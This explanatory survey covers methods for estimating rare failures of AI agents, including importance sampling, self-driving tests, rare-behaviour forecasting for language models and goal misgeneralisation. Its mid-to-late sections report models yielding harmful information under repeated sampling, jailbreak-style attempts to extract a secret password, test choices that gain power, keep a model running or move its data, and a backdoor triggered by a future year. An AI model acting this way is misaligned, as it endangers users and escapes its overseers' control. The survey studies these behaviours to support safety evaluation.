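When a developer searches for crashes under difficult conditions, a crash in the fifth episode doesn't mean that the car crashes in a fifth of its drives. To estimate the failure probability, the developer has to correct for this choice of conditions. Importance sampling does this by testing more often where failure is likely and reweighting the results. Uesato and colleagues use this method, with V denoting the validation distribution.

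1. Draw a starting condition x from V.
2. Keep it with probability √f(x). Otherwise discard it and draw again.
3. Run the agent from x. Record C = 1 if it fails and C = 0 if it doesn't.
4. Multiply C by the weight w(x) = Z/√f(x), where Z is the average of √f over a very large number of draws from V.
5. Repeat for as many episodes as the budget allows, and average the weighted outcomes.

The first two steps select each x with probability q(x) = V(x)√f(x)/Z. This q is the *proposal distribution*, and the weight is just V(x)/q(x). If a condition is ten times as common in the test as in V, each failure there counts as a tenth of a failure. Writing f\*(x) for the true chance of failure from x, the expected result is

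Σ q(x) × [V(x)/q(x)] × f\*(x) = Σ V(x) × f\*(x) = p

A poor predictor makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it, because q cancels as long as q(x) is above zero wherever failure is possible.

Suppose the kitchen robot burns its partner in one in 100 shifts with a phone call and one in a million shifts without one. If one shift in 500 has a call, p is about 0.000021, or one burn in 48,000 shifts. If the predictor is exactly right, √f is 0.1 for shifts with a call and 0.001 for the rest, which makes Z about 0.0012. Phone calls occur in 17% of test shifts, and the robot burns its partner in about one test shift in 600. Each burn during a call counts as 0.012 of a burn, and each other burn counts as 1.2. This test needs about one fifteenth as many shifts as random testing to reach the same precision.

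The square root may look arbitrary, since it seems more natural to test each condition in full proportion to its danger. Suppose the developer keeps x with probability f(x)^α, and that f is correct and above zero everywhere. The variance of one weighted outcome is then

[Σ V(x) f(x)^α] × [Σ V(x) f(x)^(1−α)] − p²

This has the same value for random testing (α = 0) as for testing in full proportion to danger (α = 1), so setting α = 1 gains nothing over random testing. At α = 1, 95% of test shifts in the kitchen would include a phone call. A burn in a shift without a call would occur about once in 21 million test shifts and would then count as 21 burns. The minimum is at α = ½, and Uesato and colleagues prove that no other proposal distribution has a lower variance.

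Estimating the true failure probability to within a factor of three, 95% of the time, took 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for driving, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid. These 14-fold and 34-fold reductions are far smaller than those in failure search. A search can stop at the first failure of any kind, whereas an estimate has to include every kind of failure in the right proportion.

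Uesato and colleagues also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, saved at different points in training. After 500,000 random episodes across the 50 versions, 36 of the versions had not failed once, so a developer relying on random testing would have had to choose among those 36 by chance. With importance sampling, they chose a version more than three times as reliable. Taking the last version would also have been a mistake, because reliability did not improve steadily over training. Average return usually improves more or less steadily, so a rising validation curve is poor evidence that rare failures are becoming rarer.

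### When the predictor is wrong

The method relies on the finished agent failing in roughly the same ways as earlier versions. Suppose early versions of the kitchen robot carried one bowl at a time and sometimes dropped it, while the finished robot carries stacks of four, which can topple onto the partner. The log from the early versions contains no toppled stacks, so the predictor may rate a busy shift with many clean bowls as safe. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is insufficient for failures this unfamiliar.

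If the predictor underrates a danger, the developer can end up worse off than with random testing. Say the kitchen has a second hazard, as common and as dangerous as the phone calls. In one shift in 500 the partner reaches across the stove, and one in 100 of those shifts ends in a burn. The true failure probability roughly doubles, to 0.000041. If the predictor puts the risk from reaching at one in 100 million, the test will produce a burn of this kind only once in 600,000 shifts, compared with once in 50,000 under random testing.

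A test of 15,000 shifts has a 97.5% chance of including no such burn, in which case the estimate is about 0.000021, half the true value. If one does occur, it counts as 12 burns, and the estimate is about 20 times too high. As with the priced failure, the estimate is unbiased but almost always too low.

Uesato and colleagues had good evidence that this did not happen in their experiments. They ran 5 million random episodes for driving and 20 million for the humanoid to measure the true failure probabilities, and the guided estimates agreed. A developer who needs the method can't run that many episodes, but some precautions require less testing. A predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate danger, which is the safer error. For the humanoid, Uesato and colleagues used a type of predictor that gives higher failure probabilities to conditions unlike any in the log. They also suggest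 running random tests in parallel and relying on those results if several failures turn up, which at worst doubles the amount of testing. None of these precautions will reveal a failure that the predictor underrates and that is too rare for random testing to find.

Errors of this kind also appear in more recent work. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses a learned model to mark out the starting states from which a controller is likely to fail. The error of its estimates shrank roughly in proportion to the number of samples, while the error of plain counting shrank with the square root of that number. But for a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, the learned region left out some actual failures. If a test samples only from such a region, weighting the samples cannot correct for the failures outside it, because they never occur in the test.

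### Accelerated testing of self-driving vehicles

A company that trains its own agent has the training logs, but a regulator or independent tester usually doesn't. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets out a method for testers without them. The method, which comes mainly from the University of Michigan, treats the vehicle as a black box.

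The tester places the driving software in simulated traffic based on recorded human driving. At each moment, the simulator considers every nearby vehicle and every manoeuvre it could make, such as cutting in. It multiplies the probability that a human driver would do this by the probability that a crash would follow. The vehicle with the highest total becomes the challenger, and its dangerous manoeuvres become more frequent, while the rest of the traffic drives normally. The weight of a whole drive is

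w = the product, over all time steps, of P(manoeuvre | situation) / q(manoeuvre | situation)

where P is the natural probability and q the altered one. Averaging w over the drives, with a zero for every drive that didn't end in a crash, gives the crash rate in normal traffic. The principle is the same as in Uesato and colleagues' estimator, but the intervention continues throughout the drive instead of ending with the choice of starting condition.

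Liu and colleagues have no earlier versions of the tested software, so they steer the test toward dangerous situations by estimating the chance of a crash from a model of a human driver in the same position. A vehicle that makes mistakes no human would make could therefore be at risk in situations that the test rarely creates.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. As a check on the simulator, the team first ran it with human-like drivers, who crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. The two rates agree partly because the team had tuned the simulator to reproduce real crash statistics. In about 3,500 laps of a simulated town, Autoware crashed an estimated 3.01 times per thousand miles,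 about 1,000 times the human rate.

The system crashed about once every 330 miles, so by the rule of three, a thousand miles of ordinary simulated traffic would probably have exposed the problem without an accelerated test. Acceleration matters for a car close to the human crash rate, which would need a million crash-free miles. The experiment shows that the procedure works from start to finish, but not how precise it would be for a safer car. The estimate also excludes perception failures, because the testers gave the software the true positions of surrounding objects.

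The test also helped find faults. At a small roundabout, if another car edged in at a particular relative position, Autoware replanned its path and then got stuck. Its developers fixed the bug after the team reported it.

Liu and colleagues test ordinary driving skills as well as measuring the crash rate, and Autoware passed 6 of 14. It handled traffic lights correctly every time but hit a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk in 79% of cases. They include such tests because one study found that over 90% of self-driving crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Concentrating on rare events would be a mistake if the vehicle can't yet handle common ones.

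*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied two guided search methods to a commercial self-driving truck system, and both found rare failures where random simulation had found none.

Turning failures into a crash rate is harder, because the weights depend on how often real drivers make each dangerous manoeuvre. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared recorded driving with the bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions that many simulators use. Accelerations more than five standard deviations from the expected value were on average about 71,000 times as common in the recordings as the Gaussian model predicted. A heavier-tailed distribution came much closer. Liu and colleagues address the problem by adjusting the rates of human error until simulated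 crashes match real ones. That corrects the totals for human drivers, but an automated car may be vulnerable to different manoeuvres. If the simulator makes one of those manoeuvres 1,000 times too rare, the resulting crashes will count for a thousandth of what they should, however many episodes the tester runs.

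## Forecasting the worst cases at deployment scale

Importance sampling relies on provoking failures, which a tester sometimes can't or shouldn't do. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, point out that provoking many severe failures may be dangerous even in a test. In the alternative they study, a tester runs ordinary test inputs, measures how close the agent came to failing on each one, and extrapolates from the closest calls to the far larger number of inputs the agent will meet in use.

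Researchers at the AI company Anthropic developed this approach for language models, the programs behind chatbots. Their paper *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* attributes the difficulty to scale, since a developer might test a model on thousands of examples while users send it billions of queries a day. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's simulation of deployment, which estimates how common a behaviour will be, loses resolution once the behaviour is rare enough.

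### A risk score for every input

Suppose the kitchen robot completes 999 test shifts without burning anyone. As a pass/fail record, this gives only an upper limit of about 0.3% on the failure probability. But each shift had its own probability of ending in a burn, which the developer can estimate by replaying it. One shift might have had a one-in-a-billion chance of a burn, and another, in which the partner kept reaching across the stove, a one-in-10,000 chance.

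*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to language model queries. It defines a query's *elicitation probability*, p, as the probability that a randomly sampled answer shows a specified behaviour. A model that refuses a harmful request once may comply on the thousandth attempt, so a query can pass a test even though its p is above zero.

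In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it checks only one answer per request. They sent 313 harmful requests to several models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave one answer to each, always choosing the most likely next word. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once for 74% of the requests.

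Drawing ten thousand samples per request takes a lot of compute, and a robot's simulator is usually slower than a chatbot. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this sampling by measuring the probability of one specific answer, which a language model computes in a single pass. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, interpolated between a model and a variant of it with less safety training.

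### Extrapolating from the ten highest scores

The method of Jones and colleagues has five steps, with all logarithms to base e.

1. Draw m test inputs from the distribution expected in deployment, and measure p for each.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Higher scores mean more risk.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For the i-th highest, estimate S, the fraction of all inputs that score at least as high, as i/(m + 1).
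4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to those ten points.
5. For a deployment of n inputs, set S to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a. Convert it back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The double logarithm maps probabilities between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line, so extending the straight line can never produce a probability above 1. We can expect a straight line because of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For a wide range of distributions, the highest of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, tends towards one of three families. In one of them, the Gumbel family, the fraction of inputs above a high score falls exponentially as the score rises, so the logarithm of that fraction falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores belong to this family, give an intuition for why, and check the assumption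 against data.

Suppose the riskiest of the 999 test shifts had a burn probability of 1 in 10,000 and the tenth riskiest had 1 in a million. Their scores would be −2.22 and −2.63, and their values of S would be 1/1,000 and 10/1,000. If the eight shifts between them lay exactly on the line through these two points, that line would have a = −5.68 and b = −19.5.

| One shift in … is at least this risky | Score ψ | Burn probability p | Source |
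|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.000001 | Test |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.0001 | Test |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.002 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 0.017 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 0.065 | Forecast |

When shifts become ten times rarer, p rises from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, so the size of its exponent shrinks by a third. The forecast assumes that it shrinks by a third again each time shifts become another ten times rarer.

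In a deployment of a million shifts, the riskiest shift would have about a 6.5% chance of a burn. Jones and colleagues call this probability the *worst-query risk*. They also forecast the *aggregate risk*, the chance that at least one of the n inputs produces the behaviour when each runs once. If the same line describes the less risky shifts too, the robot would cause about 1.3 burns in a million shifts, and the chance of at least one would be roughly 70%. Multiplying the average burn probability of the 999 test shifts by a million would give only about 0.2 burns, because most of the expected burns come from shifts too rare to appear in the test.

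### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. A language model wrote 100,000 requests about each of 19 topics. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two of Anthropic's Claude models and for the base models they were made from. For comparison, they also made forecasts by fitting a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

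Forecasts from the line missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and those from the bell curve by 2.4. The line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. A forecast that is too low makes deployment look safer than it is. When extrapolating from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

Across all sample sizes, 72% of the forecasts were that close. If this figure and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. The method was therefore usually accurate but sometimes far off, and a developer with a single evaluation set can't easily tell whether their forecast is one of the bad ones. The average error fell by about 0.7 orders of magnitude when the evaluation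 set grew from 100 to 1,000 requests.

They also ran a smaller, more realistic test that counted any answer containing a key piece of the harmful information as a success. In some cases, no evaluation request had more than a 50% chance of success, but at least one deployment request did. The forecasts predicted this jump 75% of the time.

Another experiment had no adversary. The model received one of 100,000 sets of instructions for ordinary jobs, in fields such as sales or medicine, and then chose between two actions. The bad choice gave it more power, kept it running or moved its data elsewhere. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. Developers most need forecasts for questions where no evaluation prompt made the bad choice more likely than not. On those questions both errors were larger and the gap between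 them was smaller, at 0.14 compared with 0.18.

These deployments were at most about 1,000 times as large as the evaluation sets, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would require running a billion queries. Jones and colleagues expect the same line to fit larger deployments. They did not test deployment queries drawn from a different distribution than the evaluation queries, as would happen if attackers adapted to the model.

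### Three sources of forecast error

Schwarzer and Niekum worked out mathematically where the errors come from. In simplified form, leaving out a remainder that can be large for some tails,

forecast score − highest actual score ≈ noise + curvature − missing-type gap

The noise comes from chance in which inputs appear in the test and in deployment. Even if the tail is perfectly straight, ten points determine a line only roughly, and a small error in its slope causes a larger forecast error the further the line is extended. With 44 evaluation inputs and 891 in deployment, the typical (root-mean-square) error from noise alone is as large as the effect of a 25-fold change in deployment size. Noise also raises the average forecast in most settings. When the deployment is 100 times as large as the evaluation set, the average forecast equals the highest score expected in a deployment 4.6 times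 as large as the actual one. This may partly explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated.

The method's first assumption is that the tail is straight, which makes the curvature term zero. The forecast is too low if scores rise faster than the line as inputs become rarer, and too high if they level off.

The other assumption is that the evaluation set is representative, meaning that it contains the types of input that produce the highest scores in deployment. Random sampling from the right distribution does not guarantee this. Leaving out one of these types lowers the forecast by the gap between that type's highest score and the highest score among all the other types.

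Suppose the smoke alarm goes off in one shift in 10,000 and makes the robot move fast, with a 50% chance of burning its partner. There is a 90% chance that the 999 test shifts include no alarm, in which case the forecast is still 1.3 burns in a million shifts. The million shifts will actually include about 100 alarms and 50 burns. The line would describe alarm shifts only if all ten of its points came from them, which would take around 100,000 test shifts.

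Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, even without trying to trick the model, could change its elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. An evaluation set could therefore cover every topic users ask about and still be unrepresentative because users phrase their requests differently.

Schwarzer and Niekum checked the forecasts on real user prompts labeled toxic in WildChat, a public dataset. Their risk score was the probability that a model's response begins with an offensive word. They tested eleven models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and made each forecast from 44 prompts. For all eleven, the median forecast was too low at some of the deployment sizes tested. At the size where each model's forecast did worst, the true highest probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently better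 or worse.

These results may differ from the earlier ones because of the prompts. Jones and colleagues generated all the requests on a topic from one template, whereas real users write about many things in many ways. The forecast error also depends on the size of the evaluation set. In another analysis of WildChat with a similar score, deployment was always ten times as large as the evaluation set. Forecasts made from 1,000 prompts were too low on average, while those made from 5,000 or 25,000 were too high, so a developer can't correct the method by adding a fixed safety margin.

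### Why no forecaster can infer a hidden failure type

A better formula can reduce noise and allow for curvature, but it can't supply information that the scores do not contain.

Suppose two robots behave identically in every shift without a smoke alarm, but when the alarm sounds, robot A stands still and robot B has an even chance of burning its partner. If no test shift includes an alarm, both robots produce the same 999 scores. A forecaster that uses only those scores must give both robots the same forecast, whether it fits a straight line, a curve or a neural network. Because the robots' actual risks are far apart, that forecast will be badly wrong for at least one of them.

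Always assuming the worst would protect people from robot B, but it would also mean rejecting robot A and every other robot. Experience with earlier robots doesn't solve the problem either. If their worst cases exceeded the forecasts by a certain amount on average, a developer can raise all future forecasts by that amount, but A and B will still receive the same forecast.

The argument assumes that common inputs carry no information about the rare type, but often they carry some. If robot B also jerks a little when someone drops a spoon, its scores in ordinary shifts will be higher than A's, and a forecast could reflect that. The argument also applies only to forecasters that work from scores. Robots A and B must differ internally even when their test scores agree. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the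 year is 2032. He considers methods that examine a network's internals more promising than those that look only at its behaviour.

### Training an agent to be forecastable

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the agent instead of the forecaster. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small evaluation set and a large simulated deployment. They forecast the deployment's highest scores from the evaluation set, measure the error, and adjust the network to reduce it. Training can then bring the scores of a rare type of input down towards the line, but only if that type appears in the large set.

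One experiment used a reinforcement-learning agent that had to cross an 8-by-8 grid to a goal within ten steps. Most layouts had no traps, but about 0.15% had many. The agent could see the traps and had to avoid them. The risk score was *regret*, the best possible return on a layout minus the agent's expected return. An evaluation set of 96 layouts usually contained no trapped layout, while a deployment of 1,920 contained about three.

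They compared this training with ordinary return maximisation on the same layouts. They also tried *calibration*, which corrects the forecast without changing the agent. It multiplies each forecast by one constant and adds another, both chosen to fit the results on the training layouts. The table shows the factor by which the squared forecast error fell on new layouts.

| Training | Without calibration | With calibration |
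|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original agent | 1 | 6 |
| Return maximisation | 15 | 26 |
| Forecastability training | 14 | 52 |

Without calibration, training for forecastability reduced error no more than maximising average return did. It had an advantage only when both methods were calibrated, cutting squared error 52-fold. That is roughly a 7-fold cut in the error itself, compared with 5-fold for return maximisation. Forecastability training also improved the agent more in other respects. It raised mean return by 27% and cut the worst regret by a factor of 3.5, compared with 18% and a factor of 2.6 for return maximisation.

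Average return probably did so well as a training objective because around 60 of the roughly 40,000 training layouts had traps. Both methods therefore had examples of the rare type to learn from, and neither experiment tested a type absent from training.

The grid is small enough to calculate regret exactly, which is impossible for most agents. When Schwarzer and Niekum instead estimated each score from 16 sampled episodes, training for forecastability cut the squared error about 30-fold and training to maximise return cut it about 10-fold, though results varied widely between training runs. With only one episode per layout, the forecasts still improved, but the agent's mean return fell from 0.76 to 0.16. Because regret is calculated from reward, the forecast will also omit any harm that the reward function leaves out.

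The advantage was larger in an experiment where a language model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to trick it. Forecastability training cut the squared error about 60-fold, while calibration and direct training against leaks each cut it less than 6-fold.

Making failures predictable is different from making them rare. If a kitchen robot had a 30% chance of burning its partner in every shift, its risk would be perfectly forecastable. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore normally block adjustments meant to improve the forecast by raising a risk score. Without this block, in an early version of the password experiment, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. With the block and the same early training procedure, the highest leak probability fell to a few in a trillion, but the forecast error more than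 doubled. Their final procedure improved both forecast accuracy and safety.

Training can also make a model safe and predictable by making it useless. In the first training runs on the toxic prompts, forecasts improved greatly and offensive openings almost vanished. But when three of the trained models were given 16 ordinary prompts each, none produced a usable reply, and most of the output was asterisks. A later version limited how far training could change the model. It cut the squared error only about 3-fold, but its models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. An average score on ordinary prompts would have revealed the first models' collapse immediately, but the risk forecasts did not.

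## Situations that the validation set does not contain

The third assumption was that the validation distribution covers what deployment contains. When it leaves something out, as the simulator without dogs does, running more episodes won't help. (People's reactions to the robot can also create new situations. For now, assume that nobody changes their habits on its account.)

### Two robots with the same validation record

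Suppose a kitchen robot, A, is validated on shifts in which no dog appears. A second robot, B, follows the same policy, except that it throws whatever is in its gripper when a dog is in view. If both run through the same validation shifts with the same random seeds, they observe the same kitchen in the first second and choose the same action. The kitchen then changes in the same way for both, so they also choose the same action in the next second, and so on until the shift ends. They therefore earn the same return on every shift and have the same average, CVaR, worst shift and failure rate. In a real kitchen with a dog, B's return can be as low as the reward function allows.

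*Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa et al., 2026) constructs a minimal example of this kind for robot arms, in which success from the tested starting positions does not determine success from others. A longer test would have separated the two robots that differed only when a smoke alarm sounded. In the dog example, however, the validation distribution gives dogs a probability of zero, so A and B stay tied however many shifts the test includes.

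Validation reward can't rule out a policy with a rule like B's, but this doesn't show that training tends to produce one. Nobody would add such a rule on purpose, and a robot that has never met a dog may well walk around one as it would walk around a dropped towel.

### How far the mean can be off

Coverage errors have a limited effect on the mean if novel situations are rare. Let ν be the share of deployment episodes that include a novel situation, and suppose that the other episodes follow the validation distribution V. Then

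J(π; U₀) = (1 − ν) × J(π; V) + ν × J_new

where J_new is the average return in the episodes with something new in them. Subtracting J(π; V) from both sides gives

coverage gap = ν × (J_new − J(π; V))

If every return lies between m and M, the gap is at most ν × (M − m) in either direction.

Suppose a dog appears in 1% of real shifts but never in validation, and returns run from 0 to 100. The validation mean can then be off by at most 1 point. If a robot's expected validation return is 77, its true mean lies between 76.2 and 77.2. An operator who cares only about the total amount of soup can ignore dogs. This is a good reason to trust average reward as a measure of ordinary output even when the simulator is incomplete.

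The bound is much weaker if the reward function penalizes harm heavily. With the earlier penalty of 200,000 points for a burn, returns range over 200,100 points and the bound rises to 2,001. A robot that burned someone whenever a dog appeared could have a true mean of about −1,924. Removing the penalty would return the bound to 1 point, but the robot would still burn someone in one shift out of 100.

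The developer also has to estimate ν from records of real kitchens or guess it, because validation can't provide a value.

### New levels from the same generator

Researchers usually test generalisation on newly generated levels. ProcGen, a benchmark of sixteen simple video games, builds each level from a seed that fixes its layout, textures and object positions. An agent trains on a limited set of levels, often 200, and then plays levels built from other seeds. The *generalisation gap* is its average return on the training levels minus its average return on the new ones. A large gap is a sign that the agent has memorised its training levels.

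A small gap between training and validation reward shows that the agent can handle new arrangements of familiar parts. This is interpolation, because the same generator made both sets of levels. The small gap is weaker evidence that the agent can handle changes the generator never makes. Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested policies inside and outside the validation range on simulated walking and balancing tasks. They varied two physical properties at a time, such as mass and friction, and chose policies using validation environments where these were 0.1 to 3 times their normal values. Returns stayed high on most tasks when they raised one property beyond that range, to as much as 4.5 times normal, but dropped sharply when they raised both.

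Even within the generator's range, the gap can be hard to interpret. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, argues that it needs a reference point, the return of a player who presses buttons at random. On CoinRun, one of the study's eight games, the gap was only 0.02. But the agents averaged 5.72 on held-out levels, compared with 3.28 for random play and a maximum of 10, so the small gap came from agents that were mediocre on both training and held-out levels.

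The held-out return also depends on how the program picks actions. A policy network usually outputs a probability for each action, and the program can either sample from these probabilities or always take the most likely action. Keshari compared the two rules on the same trained networks and held-out levels.

| Game | Random play | Sampled actions | Likeliest action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
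| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |

In Miner, the trained policy scored 5.1 times chance when it sampled its actions and below chance when it always took the likeliest one. Keshari suggests that an agent that always takes the likeliest action may repeat a failing move forever, whereas random play would eventually reach the goal, though the experiments don't isolate this cause. FruitBot agents did better with the likeliest action, so no fixed correction converts one score into the other. A developer who validates the kitchen robot with sampled actions and then ships it with the likeliest action has validated a different policy from the one deployed. Keshari also checked the code of twelve earlier ProcGen projects. Eleven tested on held-out levels, all with sampled actions, and nine of them didn't explicitly set the rule in their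 evaluation code.

These agents trained for only 8 million steps, compared with the usual 25 million, and most were far from expert. A network with more training often settles on one action in each state, which makes the two rules nearly equivalent. However, Heist agents still did no better than chance on held-out levels after 25 million steps. Their return there was 3.00, compared with 6.94 on their training levels, where they scored about twice as much as random play.

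### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example of a failure outside the generator's range also uses CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which gives 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the generator always put the coin at the far right, against a wall. The agents learned to get there reliably on a wide variety of levels.

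The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level, jumping over obstacles as skilfully as before. It sometimes picked up the coin on the way, a little more often than an agent that could not see it, so the coin influenced its behaviour slightly.

Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its abilities in the new environment but earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different goal. To distinguish this from incompetence, they compare how well a recorded path is explained by an agent heading for some goal and by one following a fixed rule with no goal. In a small grid world, a path to the goal's former location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed. The probability was 7% for a path in which the agent repeated memorised moves and got stuck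 because its starting point had changed.

The distinction matters for safety because a capable agent can skillfully pursue the wrong goal, rather than just failing at its task as a clumsy agent does when it falls into a pit. Suppose a kitchen robot earns points only for using clean bowls, and the clean bowls in the simulator are always on the left counter. The robot may learn to fetch bowls from the left. In a kitchen where the dirty bowls are on the left, it would then serve soup in dirty bowls, quickly and without spilling any.

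Ordinary validation can't reveal the problem, because new levels from the same generator also have the coin at the right. In those levels, running to the end and running to the coin produce the same actions and the same 10 points. The reward function is correct, unlike in reward hacking. The return drops when the coin is placed elsewhere, so even average reward would reveal the failure if the validation set included such levels. A developer could write a test like this by hand, as Knott and colleagues did for Overcooked, but would first have to think of moving the coin.

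The agent's estimate of future reward was no help either. PPO, the training method, produces this estimate with a second network called a critic. The estimate rose near the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The policy and the critic had apparently learned different wrong goals. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall, although the critic gave the highest value to standing next to it.

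### How many revealing levels are enough

Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more variation reduced it further. Small variations were less effective. In a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese, Langosco and colleagues first kept the cheese in the upper right corner, then let it appear anywhere in a region around that corner. The agent kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

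Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured what share of training levels must expose a wrong goal for standard training to correct it. The share was about 10% in two of their three maze games and about 1% in the third.

The same arithmetic that bounds the mean also proves that the wrong goal can survive training. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and α is the share of training levels on which the right and wrong goals require different behaviour, then a policy that follows the wrong goal everywhere loses at most α in mean return. Real training stops short of the best possible mean by some small amount ε. If α is no larger than ε, training can end with the wrong-goal policy.

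If 1% of validation levels have a moved coin, an agent that ignores the coin's new position loses at most 1% of the range of returns in average validation reward, which is easy to mistake for noise. But the moved coin is then an edge case rather than a novel situation, so someone who looks through the lowest-scoring episodes could spot the pattern.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training on levels selected for high regret, the shortfall from the best possible return. In the game with cheese in a corner, the agent learned the right goal when only 1% of generated levels were revealing. But a selector that can only replay generated levels can't find a kind that the generator never produces. When the generator produced no revealing levels, the method worked only if the program could also edit levels in ways that created some.

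### The same effect in newer agents

The coin is still the standard illustration, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it to explain how a model can learn the wrong lesson from training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls the underlying condition *goal-environment ambiguity*, in which two goals produce the same behaviour in training but can produce different behaviour elsewhere.

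Developers would benefit from being able to predict which of the possible goals an agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach a particular object in a maze, such as a red cross, or first one object and then another. They then gave each agent a choice between two objects, using 276 different pairs. A single score per object predicted which of the two an agent would pick more often in 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores, although training had not rewarded any such ranking. Agents trained on two objects in turn also kept a preference for features of the first, so a validation test on the latest task could miss a goal left over from earlier training.

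These agents usually followed shape over colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse in a similar maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Both results come from toy mazes, and Brown and Young trained each agent only once, but the disagreement suggests developers shouldn't rely on a general rule about which feature an agent will follow.

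Larger systems show related failures. Vision-language-action models control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. They learn largely from demonstrations, so their failures are evidence about test coverage more than about reinforcement learning. Many of them score above 90% on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle in a basket. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the test tasks are the training tasks with barely visible changes in the objects' starting positions. When the researchers moved objects further, most models' success rates fell to zero or close to it. An arm would reach for where the bottle used to be, and when the researchers removed the bottle, it would close its gripper on empty air.

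This looks more like a memorised movement than a competent pursuit of the wrong goal. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports a result closer to the coin example. When researchers changed the instruction to name a different object, the models consistently carried out the original task.

Ide and colleagues found two models that closely resemble robots A and B. In six of ten LIBERO tasks, the object to be picked up is in the same place in all 50 standard starts. Ide and colleagues moved it by 4 to 12 centimetres and kept only the new positions at which a third model usually succeeded, to make sure that the task was still possible.

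| Model | Standard starts | Moved object |
|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 97.8% | 22.1% |
| π0.5 | 98.2% | 89.5% |

Further training can make an agent less reliable under changed conditions without lowering its standard score. After Ide and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on a single task, its success rate stayed at 100% from standard starts but fell from 93.3% to 34.7% when the object was moved.

As with the Miner agents, the result depends partly on settings outside the network. The figures in the table are for models that carry out ten movements before using a new camera image. With its default setting of 50, π0.5 succeeded with only 40.2% of moved objects. *RageVLA* (2026) uses much the same fix as the random coins, placing every object at a random position and angle in the training scenes. The resulting policy gets worse far more slowly than π0.5 as objects move further from their usual places.

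A language model can also fail in this way, at least when researchers build it to. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prepared a small model that sometimes answered multiple-choice questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and sometimes did the opposite. Reinforcement learning on A questions raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63% but lowered accuracy on B questions from 40% to zero, although the questions were identical apart from the label. This artificial set-up shows that reward can rise on one set of tasks while the model fails completely on another, but it does not show that this is common.

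### When validation environments become training material

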